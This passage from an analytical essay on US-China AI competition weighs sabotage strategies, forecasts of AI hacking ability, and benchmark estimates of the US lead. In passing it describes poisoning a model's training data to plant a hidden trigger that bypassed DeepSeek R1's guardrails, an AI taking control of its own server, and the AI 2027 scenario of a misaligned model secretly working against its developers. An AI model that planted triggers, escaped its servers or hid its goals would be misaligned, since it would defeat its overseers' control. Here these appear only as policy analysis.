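A leader can also prepare for sabotage. Mueller lists active defenses that intercept attacks, concealment of the real targets, hardening, and enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one site. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, have since made such resilience part of a proposed national strategy, meant to discourage attacks and to keep any that occur from disrupting American progress. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive version, which they call risky, in which the US would also promise massive retaliation and obscure its progress.

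Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Such defenses would protect the leader from the covert attacks that states are most willing to attempt, and fear of retaliation would deter most other attacks. But a rival desperate enough to attack anyway would have no milder option to try first.

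Hardening also takes time, and a leader only two months ahead has little to spare. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a leader refusing all transparency would confirm its rivals' suspicions.

### Whether the leader would give in

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue, in an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply, that a threatened leader may as well continue its project and hope the attack fails. Halting would mean losing the project, which is also the worst an attack could do. MIRI adds that the threat is weaker still if sabotage only delays the project, because a state that believes it is racing for its survival won't give up to avoid a delay.

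Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a rival could keep escalating, and that no state would pursue superintelligence at all costs if it expected this. Escalation does add the risk of war to the leader's losses. But the attacker is then threatening to punish the leader, not just to sabotage its project, so the critics' doubts about whether anyone would risk a nuclear war apply again. Which side is right depends on how the leader's government regards the risk of war, and a cautious government might well settle.

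### Delaney's estimate

Delaney gives MAIM a roughly 25 percent chance, the product of three estimates: 70 percent that China fears losing power, 60 percent that it then causes at least six months' delay, and 60 percent that the US then backs down.

Delaney's reasons for these estimates point in both directions. Delaney expects China's awareness of AI to grow, but thinks its establishment may struggle to take talk of decisive advantage seriously. The strategic case for sabotage seems strong, but starting it may be psychologically and institutionally difficult. It may be easier if the two countries are already fighting over Taiwan. Delaney also thinks a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons, while the US would badly want to avoid a major war. The 25 percent estimate is consistent with an essay Delaney co-wrote, which argues that mutual sabotage probably won't work,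 but it is too high to count as a dismissal.

The six-month threshold is about the size of the lead that Wildeford and Delaney assume, so a six-month delay would cancel that lead if both projects moved at the same speed. If the lead were two months, a two-month delay would be enough, and a delay of at least two months must be at least as likely as one of at least six.

If a critic persuaded Delaney to halve the second figure, from 60 percent to 30, the product would fall to about 13 percent. The third figure might fall too, because the US would have less reason to back down if it expected less damage. If that figure dropped to 40 percent, the product would be about 8 percent.

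But the second figure combines the chance that China attacks with the chance that its attacks achieve six months of delay, and a critic could halve it by doubting either one. Suppose that China, once it fears losing power, attacks only a third of the time, but nine in ten of its attacks delay the US by at least six months. With a 70 percent chance that China has this fear, there is a 21 percent chance of a delay of six months or more and only a 2 percent chance of an attack that achieves less.

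If China instead attacks nine times in ten, but only a third of its attacks cause a delay of at least six months, the chance of a long delay is again 21 percent, and Delaney's product is again about 13 percent. But there is now a 42 percent chance of an attack that falls short of six months, and some of those attacks would still delay the leader by two or three months. These numbers are only illustrative, but it matters which claim a critic is making, because a two-month lead is fairly safe if China rarely attacks and much less safe if it usually attacks but falls short of six months.

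## The case that sabotage would help the leader more than the pursuer

So far the attacker has mostly been China, and the target has been a leading American AI project. But the leader can attack too, and Dean expects it to gain from a cyberwar because the most capable AI would also be the best at hacking.

### Dean's forecast

Dean measures an AI's hacking skill by its *hacking horizon*. An AI with a horizon of five hours succeeds at half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person team five hours. The table shows Dean's forecast of these horizons and of how much research speed each project loses to the other's sabotage.

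| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCent's loss | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| OpenBrain's loss | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| OpenBrain's advantage | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |

In Dean's forecast, sabotage barely matters to either side until the summer of 2027. Then OpenBrain's hacking advantage jumps from 4x to 50x and DeepCent's losses rise sharply, while OpenBrain never loses more than 5 percent. Dean expects AI to improve defense too, since each side's agents keep finding and patching bugs in their own systems.

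Dean defines the loss as the percentage of the rival's progress multiplier that sabotage prevents "from increasing from one period to the next". This could mean a share of the whole multiplier or only of its recent growth. A footnote suggests the whole multiplier, with the example that China slowed OpenBrain to a multiplier of 25 in August 2027, when it would otherwise have reached 27.78.

That is a loss of 10 percent, but the table shows OpenBrain losing only 3 percent in August, which would put the undisturbed multiplier at about 25.8. Dean probably used DeepCent's percentage by mistake. If OpenBrain did lose 10 percent, both projects would lose the same percentage in August, and sabotage would not clearly favor the leader until the last months of the year.

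### The poll behind the numbers

Dean supports the December figure with a poll from an online forecasting session on AI security in January 2025. The session had ten participants and a response rate of 90 percent, so apparently nine people answered. They were asked to imagine a cyberwar over AI between the US and China in which the Chinese AI had a hacking horizon of one day. They estimated how long the American AI's horizon would have to be for the US to add at least one month to its lead within three months. The group's answer was 23.2 days, about 23 times the Chinese AI's horizon. Dean reads this as a range of roughly 10 to 50 times, which OpenBrain reaches by December 2027.

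With only nine answers, one or two people with extreme views could have changed the result a lot. The participants presumably knew more about computer security than most people, but they were still guessing about a kind of conflict that nobody has seen.

The one-day baseline is a bigger problem, because by December 2027 DeepCent's horizon is 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for a top team. An advantage of 23 times might matter a great deal when the weaker AI can manage only a day's work, because plenty of flaws probably take more than a day and less than three weeks to find. It might matter much less once both AIs can find nearly every flaw, or once defenders have used similar AIs to repair them. Dean tentatively expects both sides to approach a limit in 2028 that favors defense. If so, the leader may have only a few months in which its better hackers can do serious damage.

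The same session gives a reason to doubt that OpenBrain would lose only 5 percent. Participants estimated that an AI with a horizon of about 271 days could take control of the server it runs on, even in a data center built to withstand ordinary state hackers. Dean converts this horizon to roughly 3,000 hours, which DeepCent's AI exceeds by December. An AI that skilled might well do more damage than Dean allows for, even though attacking from abroad is harder than attacking from inside a data center and OpenBrain has a far better AI defending it.

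Dean also assumes that the best AI is the best hacker, and the forecast can't be used to test this. Up to December 2026, Dean projects hacking ability from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. OpenBrain's AI is projected to solve all of them by then, so Dean extends the AI's hacking horizon after that date in step with its progress multiplier. This makes an AI that does more for research a better hacker by construction.

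### How much advantage a lead gives

The poll's threshold of 23 times can be compared with measured progress. If hacking horizons double every *d* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead has an advantage of

2^(L/d).

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in an August 2026 report on automated AI research that the cyber capabilities of AI double roughly every five months. At that rate, a seven-month lead would make the leader's cyber capabilities about 2.6 times the pursuer's. A 23-fold advantage would require a lead of nearly 23 months.

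Other estimates of the doubling time give similar results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of a hacking task by how long human experts take to complete it, or how long they estimate it would take. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task that AI models complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At these rates, a seven-month lead multiplies the length of task that models can complete by 2.3 to 2.8, and the 23-fold advantage would require a lead of 21 to 26 months.

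AISI has also directly measured the gap in hacking ability, though not between the two governments' best systems. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download, was six to ten months. At IFP's doubling time, a gap of four to seven months gives the leader a 1.7- to 2.6-fold advantage.

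These measurements could understate the leader's advantage. AISI compares release dates, and a company may have a much stronger model it hasn't released. The longest task in AISI's test takes an expert 12 hours, and two models from the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, already succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test can't measure the difference between a strong hacker and one 23 times stronger. Both models also beat the earlier trend by a wide margin, and in May AISI didn't yet know whether a faster trend had begun.

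But the doubling time would have to fall a very long way. A seven-month lead would give a 23-fold advantage only if hacking horizons doubled every month and a half, and a two-month lead only if they doubled about every 13 days. Dean's forecast does include growth this fast, with OpenBrain's horizon rising 500-fold between August and December 2027, or doubling roughly every two weeks. So the forecast is consistent only if there is an intelligence explosion and hacking ability keeps up with it.

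Before an explosion, Dean's estimates and the measurements agree fairly well. Dean estimates the leader's advantage in December 2026 at 2.5 times, close to what a seven-month lead gives at a five-month doubling time. At that level, Dean expects sabotage to slow DeepCent by 2 percent and OpenBrain by 1 percent. A leader would gain almost nothing by attacking then and would do better to wait, whereas a pursuer has reason to attack before the leader's advantage grows.

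### What a pursuer has besides AI

A country can be good at sabotage without having the best AI. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Mahmood (2026) worries that the pursuer will sabotage the leader. China has one of the world's largest forces of state hackers, and they run dozens of campaigns against American targets every year. Mahmood thinks China might eventually delete training checkpoints, put subtle bugs into training code or take data centers offline.

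Mahmood's main example is data poisoning. In 2025 a Western researcher spent almost nothing to plant a hidden trigger in DeepSeek's R1, by changing text on the open internet that he guessed AI companies were using for training. Mahmood also cites an experiment in which Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters, and that larger models didn't require more. Neither attack depended on having a better AI than the victim.

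These examples show that a weaker side can tamper with a stronger side's model, but not that it can delay the project. The trigger let the researcher get around R1's safety guardrails after release, and nothing in Mahmood's account suggests that it delayed DeepSeek. To slow a leader down, poisoned data would have to make the model noticeably worse or frighten the company into retraining it. Both sides can also use this method, and the victim in this case was Chinese.

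Insiders may help China more than the United States. Participants in Dean's 2025 session estimated a 51 percent chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one spy or coerced person, compared with 32 percent for a Chinese project. An insider with access to training code may not need a highly capable AI to damage it. Dean also expects DeepCent to have better security than OpenBrain for much of 2027, because DeepCent's work is concentrated in one place while OpenBrain's data centers are spread out. Dean still expects China to lose more, judging that its weaker hacking AI outweighs the poorer American security.

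The leader's own products may also narrow the gap in hacking. Mahmood reports that Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Anthropic's models, which they could use to train their own. A Chinese hacking unit could presumably rent an American model in the same way, unless the company had held that model back. An attacker could also make many more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI put the cost of one long attack on a simulated network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a ratio of about 70 to one. DeepSeek's model got less far, though, and repeated attempts won't help at a step that is too hard for it.

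The leader has a similar advantage in numbers if it has more compute. Mahmood cites an estimate that all the AI computing power in China is only a fifth of Google's. Even if American and Chinese models were equally skilled, the US could run far more copies, using some to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems and others to repair American ones. An advantage in compute is arguably a better reason to expect the leader to win a cyberwar than a few months' lead in model quality, because it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

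If one side had a twofold or threefold advantage, it seems quite possible that spies, lax security or willingness to take risks would matter more than which side had the better AI. Dean's premise is much easier to believe if the advantage is 50-fold.

### Sabotage in the AI 2027 story

Sabotage does little for the leader during most of *AI 2027*. The American cyberattacks of February 2027 achieve little because China has air-gapped DeepCent's main site and limited what each group of workers there can see. DeepCent hurries to start running the model stolen from OpenBrain, and within a month or so the model is helping DeepCent use its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

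Fear of attack does limit how China uses its AI compute. By August it keeps 60 percent of that compute at the protected site. DeepCent uses another 15 percent elsewhere, but only for less important work, and chips at poorly secured sites are not part of the national effort. Meanwhile, the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers.

Sabotage comes up again in October, when OpenBrain's oversight committee debates whether to stop using its suspect model, Agent-4. Those who want to keep using it argue that protecting the lead through sabotage would probably take physical strikes, which seem as extreme and unlikely as a last-minute treaty. They have a reason to play down the alternatives, but their view fits Dean's figures. At a loss of 10 percent, the August rate, DeepCent would fall behind by only about three extra days a month.

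Dean's 40 percent figure for December applies to the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing. By then OpenBrain has Agent-5, a superhuman successor that Agent-4 designed. Agent-5 appeals to the committee partly because it could carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China.

In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and spends October training a safer but weaker model. By December the United States and China have AIs of similar ability, and their cyberwar is deadlocked. Even so, American attacks and the threat of them slow DeepCent by about 25 percent, counting the time it spends on precautions. OpenBrain loses less because it has more compute, and because DeepCent, with nearly everything at one site, has to guard especially carefully against a single failure.

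This 25 percent is hard to reconcile with the poll. Participants thought that a slowdown of about a third would require a 23-fold advantage in hacking, yet in the story a leader with no advantage in AI causes a slowdown three-quarters as large. The burden of precautions may explain some of the difference. If the story is right, compute and geography could let the leader gain from a cyberwar even after it has lost its lead in AI. That would strengthen the general claim but weaken Dean's explanation of it.

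By February 2028, OpenBrain has pulled slightly ahead again and is slowing China by 40 percent. Hundreds of thousands of AI agents are looking for ways to disrupt the protected site. The most promising methods avoid the site's network and target new chip shipments, the few humans still involved, and the power supply.

The sabotage still doesn't give OpenBrain much room for caution. In April some of its alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, beg for more time to check the new superintelligence. The company goes ahead because DeepCent is too close behind, even though OpenBrain has five times as much compute by then. The story is fiction, so it is weak evidence, but its writers evidently didn't think that slowing a rival by 40 percent would make a leader feel safe.

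### Buying time for safety

Each month that sabotage delays the pursuer is a month the leader could spend on caution. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies partly by how much time they leave for safety work. In Plan C, a company uses its existing lead of two to nine months. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Sabotage might in principle lengthen a Plan C lead to the Plan B range, but it would have to be very effective. Extending a two-month lead to a year means delaying the pursuer by ten months, which would take about two years even if sabotage slowed the pursuer by 40 percent.

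Smaller gains in lead time could still be useful. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. The company keeps improving its AIs until they are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research. It then pauses and spends most of its lead making sure they are trustworthy enough to do that work. The pause comes late because more capable AIs can do more safety research per month. An extra month during the pause would probably be worth more than an extra month now.

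Under the plan, AI labor can help gain lead time. AIs might design ways to verify an international agreement, or develop missiles and drones that could threaten a rival's data centers. After people have handed over control, the AIs themselves might need to stall competitors through a deal or sabotage.

A leader that wants to use AI hackers to sabotage its rival so that it can safely pause may have to postpone the pause, because its advantage in hacking comes from having much better AI, and a pause stops that AI from improving. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* lists the need for capabilities useful in sabotage as a possible reason to go past the normal stopping point. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would have to let Agent-4, the model it would be pausing to investigate, build Agent-5 to get its 50-fold advantage. Attacks on power lines or chip shipments avoid this problem because they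 depend less on superhuman hacking, but they are harder to hide and more likely to start a war.

Sabotage would also be less necessary if the pursuer advanced mainly by copying. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* considers a case in which American security is bad and most Chinese progress comes from leaked models and algorithms. Slowing down early would then barely hurt the leader, because the pursuer would have less to copy. Mahmood believes Chinese developers depend heavily on imitating American models. If so, a pause might slow both countries, at least until the pursuer learned to make progress on its own.

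A government can also lengthen its lead without attacking anyone. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection of model weights, and action against the copying of American models, partly to give the US more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. It also recommends counterintelligence operations that track and mislead industrial spies. Feeding false results to a rival that relies on stolen research comes close to sabotage, but the rival could hardly complain in public without admitting the theft.

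None of these methods guarantees that the leader will use the time for safety. In the racing branch of *AI 2027*, DeepCent is three months behind by November 2027 instead of two, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race continues. The longer lead makes slowing down less risky for OpenBrain, but it also makes victory look closer. Even the plan for a responsible company assumes that the company's leaders will lean toward proceeding, and it predicts that real AI companies will increase capabilities too quickly.

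This objection is strong but not decisive. The committee in *AI 2027* votes 6–4 in both endings, once to continue and once to slow down, so two members changing their minds would reverse either decision. An extra month or two of lead could plausibly persuade them, but it could also persuade two others that a treaty was unnecessary. Sabotage is more likely to improve safety if the leader commits to a pause beforehand, and it may help very little if the leader waits until it has the extra time to decide how to use it.

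Sabotage could also push the pursuer to cut corners. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same hidden faults as Agent-4 but can't stop to fix them without falling further behind. It settles for a quick method that seems good enough, and ends up with an AI that secretly doesn't care about China. More sabotage would put DeepCent under even more pressure. The US might gain a few months to work carefully on its own project, but it would do so by making its rival's project more dangerous, and an AI that escaped Chinese control would threaten Americans too.

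## How large the lead is, in scenarios and in measurements

Estimates of the American lead over China run from under two months to two years. The shortest come from comparing the test scores of released models, and the longest from comparing how many AI chips each country has. A project could lose a two-month lead in one bad quarter, but a saboteur would probably need a long campaign to erase a two-year lead.

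### What forecasters assume

In *AI 2027*, China is about six months behind in mid-2026, and stealing OpenBrain's model cuts the gap to two months. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. Wildeford and Delaney also assume that China is about six months behind.

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so a lead of a few months matters less.

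Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, proposes a much longer lead as a goal. It argues that the US and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. They would have to stop China from smuggling American chips and renting them abroad, and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. If they do neither, Anthropic expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind in 2028. It estimated that the American lead was "at least several months" in May 2026. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, so its estimate of what restrictions could achieve may be optimistic.

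Scott Alexander reaches a similar number by counting chips. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), he estimates that the US has ten times as much compute as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. This implies that the compute behind leading models grows by a factor of three to ten each year. At that rate, a twofold advantage would give a lead of only four to seven months. Alexander says the American advantage in newly added compute could fall to about twofold if the US sold China its better chips.

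Anthropic cites a study that found the US would have about 11 times China's compute under tighter restrictions. Alexander's conversion from compute to time makes that a lead of 12 to 25 months, almost exactly what Anthropic hopes for. But Alexander believed the US already had a tenfold compute advantage in 2025, and nobody who tested the models that year found China one to two years behind. Either compute matters less than the conversion implies or China has other ways of keeping up. Alexander notes that each country's advances quickly spread to the other or are stolen.

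### How a test score becomes a number of months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, and its scores don't measure time. To measure a lead in months, researchers combine many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then find when the leader first had a model as good as the pursuer's best.

The US government's testing center for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), builds its scale the way examiners compare students who have sat different exams. It gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

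p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and also accounts for how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago an American model first surpassed it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, when the gap reached 14 months. That was the largest gap in Epoch's data, which run to about the end of 2025. The smallest was four months and the average was seven.

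The rule for deciding when two models are equally good can change the measured lag by months. Epoch AI's comparison with China treats scores within one point as equal. For a later comparison of open-weight and closed models, covering January to May 2026, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. That generous rule gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher score gave six months, and the two-month difference is as long as DeepCent's entire lag in *AI 2027*.

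The measured lag also depends on the day chosen, because companies improve their models in separate releases rather than continuously. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the best American models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first to reach K3.1 Pro's score, at the start of September 2026. Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro 52 days later, on October 23, and published its weights on November 4, when the lag was 64 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. A pursuer's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model, so the average lag is usually longer than the lag at a launch.

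Researchers can also measure the gap by the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does this with data from METR, a nonprofit that times how long people need for software tasks and checks which of them AI models can do. It found that the best closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is

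5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

### Looking back and looking forward

All of these figures are backward-looking, as a lead is by definition. A government that wants to know when its rival will catch up needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long the pursuer will take to reach the leader's present level.

How far behind a project is can differ a lot from how long it needs to catch up. Open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, but Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. At that rate, open models would reach the current level of closed models in about three months. If both trends continued, they would draw level with the leaders in a little under a year.

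In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to scores on Epoch's index in July 2026. By that estimate, Chinese models had reached the level American models reached about six months earlier. But the American line was steeper, so Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, until March 2027, a gap of 11 months.

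This forecast now looks too pessimistic about China's progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the index Raschka uses, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 just one point below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index. If the two indexes roughly agree, Moonshot needed six and a half months, not 11. But they may not agree, since they gave quite different results for Moonshot's previous model.

### What the measurements show

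*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), from the cyber threat intelligence company Recorded Future, estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind in May 2025 and that the gap was shrinking. A year later, the US government's CAISI (2026) estimated a longer gap. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated by then, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On CAISI's scale, every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly 12 times as high.

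The next Chinese model that CAISI assessed was somewhat closer. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in a test of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months. But K3 had caught up in only some respects, and three measurements of its lag, made within a few weeks, differed by more than a factor of three. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index, the lag was 4.4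 to 5.3 months. Raschka used a third index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, and put the lag at 95 days when K3's weights came out.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic was still ahead, and its Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's December comparison with 368 to K3.1 Pro's 337. Raschka's method includes only open-weight models among the pursuers, so it would miss a stronger closed model from China, which Alibaba's Qwen4-Max might be.

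For most of this period, the best open-weight models and the best Chinese models were nearly the same. Epoch's data for April 2026 show Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 points, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max preview at 150.2. But Anthropic says Chinese companies are starting to keep the weights of their best models private. If so, the lag of open-weight models will increasingly overstate China's lag.

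### Why benchmark choice matters so much

A company can make its model look closer to the leaders by choosing which results to publish. DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested that V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them were private. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on well-known tests, with 90 percent against 96 on graduate-level science questions. It fell further behind on the private tests, scoring 44 percent against 78 on translating software into other programming languages and 46 against 79 on abstract reasoning puzzles.

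*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch suggests that developers of open models may work harder to raise their scores on public tests. A saboteur or a defense ministry should therefore give more weight to the longer lags, since a rival's research will involve problems that aren't on public tests.

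Indexes also differ in the skills they count. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, and Chinese models do well at both. K3 did much worse in advanced mathematics, where it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The newsletter Interconnects suspects that the index is a bit unrepresentative of the true frontier, and warns that an average can hide one very weak result. There may be no neutral way to choose benchmarks. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* says it chose its own by "a combination of personal taste and popularity".

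The gap has stayed fairly wide in hacking, the skill that matters most for sabotage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

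Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed this gap a little. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Anthropic's model, which was released in June, four months before K3.1 Pro. AISI concludes that its July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap has broadly held.

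### Models that companies haven't released

Every measurement so far compares models that outsiders can test, but the race depends on the best models inside each project, because those are the ones that help with research.

Mythos Preview gives some idea of the gap between internal and public models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from February 24, 2026. Selected partners got it in April, and the public got a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, in June. Anthropic therefore had this level of capability about three and a half months before the public did. That may overstate the usual gap, because the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later described, as scaling01 points out, and Anthropic was unusually cautious about this model. Still, scaling01 presumed in July that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training, and Fable 5.1 didn't come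 out until September.

Chinese companies hold models back too, so only the difference between the two delays affects the lead:

true lead = public lead + leader's release delay − pursuer's release delay.

Suppose Chinese models come out two months after comparable American ones, and American companies release a model three and a half months after it first works, while Chinese companies take one month. The true lead is then four and a half months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the Chinese delay is, but it is probably shorter than the American one. Scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the true lead.

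This also means that if a leader releases less, its public lead can shrink while its real lead grows. That could happen if a government decided that its best AI was too dangerous or too valuable to sell.

### How much of the pursuit is copying

Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed close largely by getting around export controls and through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has good evidence about the fraudulent accounts that Mahmood describes, because it runs the service they were using, but it is harder to tell how much the accounts helped the companies. Scaling01 found that Chinese companies' scores have risen faster than American companies' scores since about August to October 2025, and considers distillation a possible reason. But even without distillation, following is easier than leading, because the leader has already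 shown which methods work.

Distillation might also explain why Chinese models lag further in some skills than in others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explanation for K3's weakness in hacking. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so there is plausibly less hacking skill to copy from them.

If the leader kept its next model private, a rival that depends on copying would have less to copy, and its lag might grow well beyond anything in the benchmark data. So a measured lag of three months doesn't show that China could reach AGI three months after an American project that had stopped selling access.

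### The best model and the number of copies

Running more copies of a model speeds up research as well as hacking. Benchmarks measure how good a single model is, not how many AI researchers a project could put to work or how many experiments they could run.

On this measure, the US is much further ahead than the scores suggest. Anthropic cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies also use American chips, some of them smuggled or rented abroad, so their disadvantage is smaller than these figures suggest. Scaling01 adds that Chinese models tend to need more computation to reach the same answer, so they can run even fewer copies.

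The gap in compute probably matters more as AI takes over research. In 2026, a Chinese company can stay a few months behind by hiring excellent people, copying what it can and concentrating its chips on one good model. During an intelligence explosion, it would be competing against perhaps ten times as many automated researchers as it had itself. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to produce better algorithms and then a lasting lead. The measured lead may therefore describe today's race fairly well but understate how far behind China would be a year into automated research.

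But *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. It gives OpenBrain twice the compute of all China, yet DeepCent is only two months behind in October 2027. A real race with a tenfold difference in compute would probably be less close, unless the Chinese government put most of its chips into one project and the American companies kept dividing theirs.

### How close the American companies are to each other

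The leading American companies are about as close to each other as they are to China, and sometimes closer. In Epoch's data for the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was first with 159.4 points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark had 155.1. Each model's margin of error is larger than the four points between first and last.

OpenAI passed Opus 4.7's score on March 5, six weeks before Anthropic released that model. By late May, OpenAI led both Anthropic and Google by about 12 weeks, by the rule Epoch uses for China. But these figures leave out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. Scaling01 estimates it would have scored 161, which would have put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in April.

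First place has changed hands often. Google took it from OpenAI in February 2026, by less than a point, and lost it two weeks later. Anthropic had the best public model by June, with Fable 5, and still did in December. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 found in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were improving along nearly the same path, while Google had fallen behind the best Chinese models.

By late October, OpenAI was also behind a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had overtaken GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had reached K3.1 Pro's level at the start of September, so by late October OpenAI was at least seven weeks behind Anthropic, if the Intelligence Index and Raschka's index agree. Judging by public models, Anthropic's closest competitor at that point may have been Chinese.

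*AI 2027* was about right to put China six months behind in mid-2026, which is within the range that CAISI, Epoch and scaling01 found. It seems to have overestimated OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals. Several American companies are within about three months of each other, so a shorter delay than the scenario implies could put another of them in first place.

### The estimates side by side

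The American lead over China in late 2026 seems most likely to be three to eight months, counting unreleased models. It would be near three months if the indexes most favorable to Kimi K3.1 Pro are right and American companies hold their models back only slightly longer than Chinese ones do. It would be closer to eight if private tests and models like Mythos Preview deserve more weight. DeepCent's two-month lag would be unusually short unless China also stole a leading model. A lead of a year or more is possible by 2028, but no broad measurement from 2026 shows one.

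The "assumed" leads in the table include those that forecasters inferred from something other than models' performance. Each lead is the US's lead over China unless otherwise noted.

| Lead | What it compares | Kind | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Leading US project over China, before the theft | Assumed | Mid-2026 in the story | *AI 2027* |
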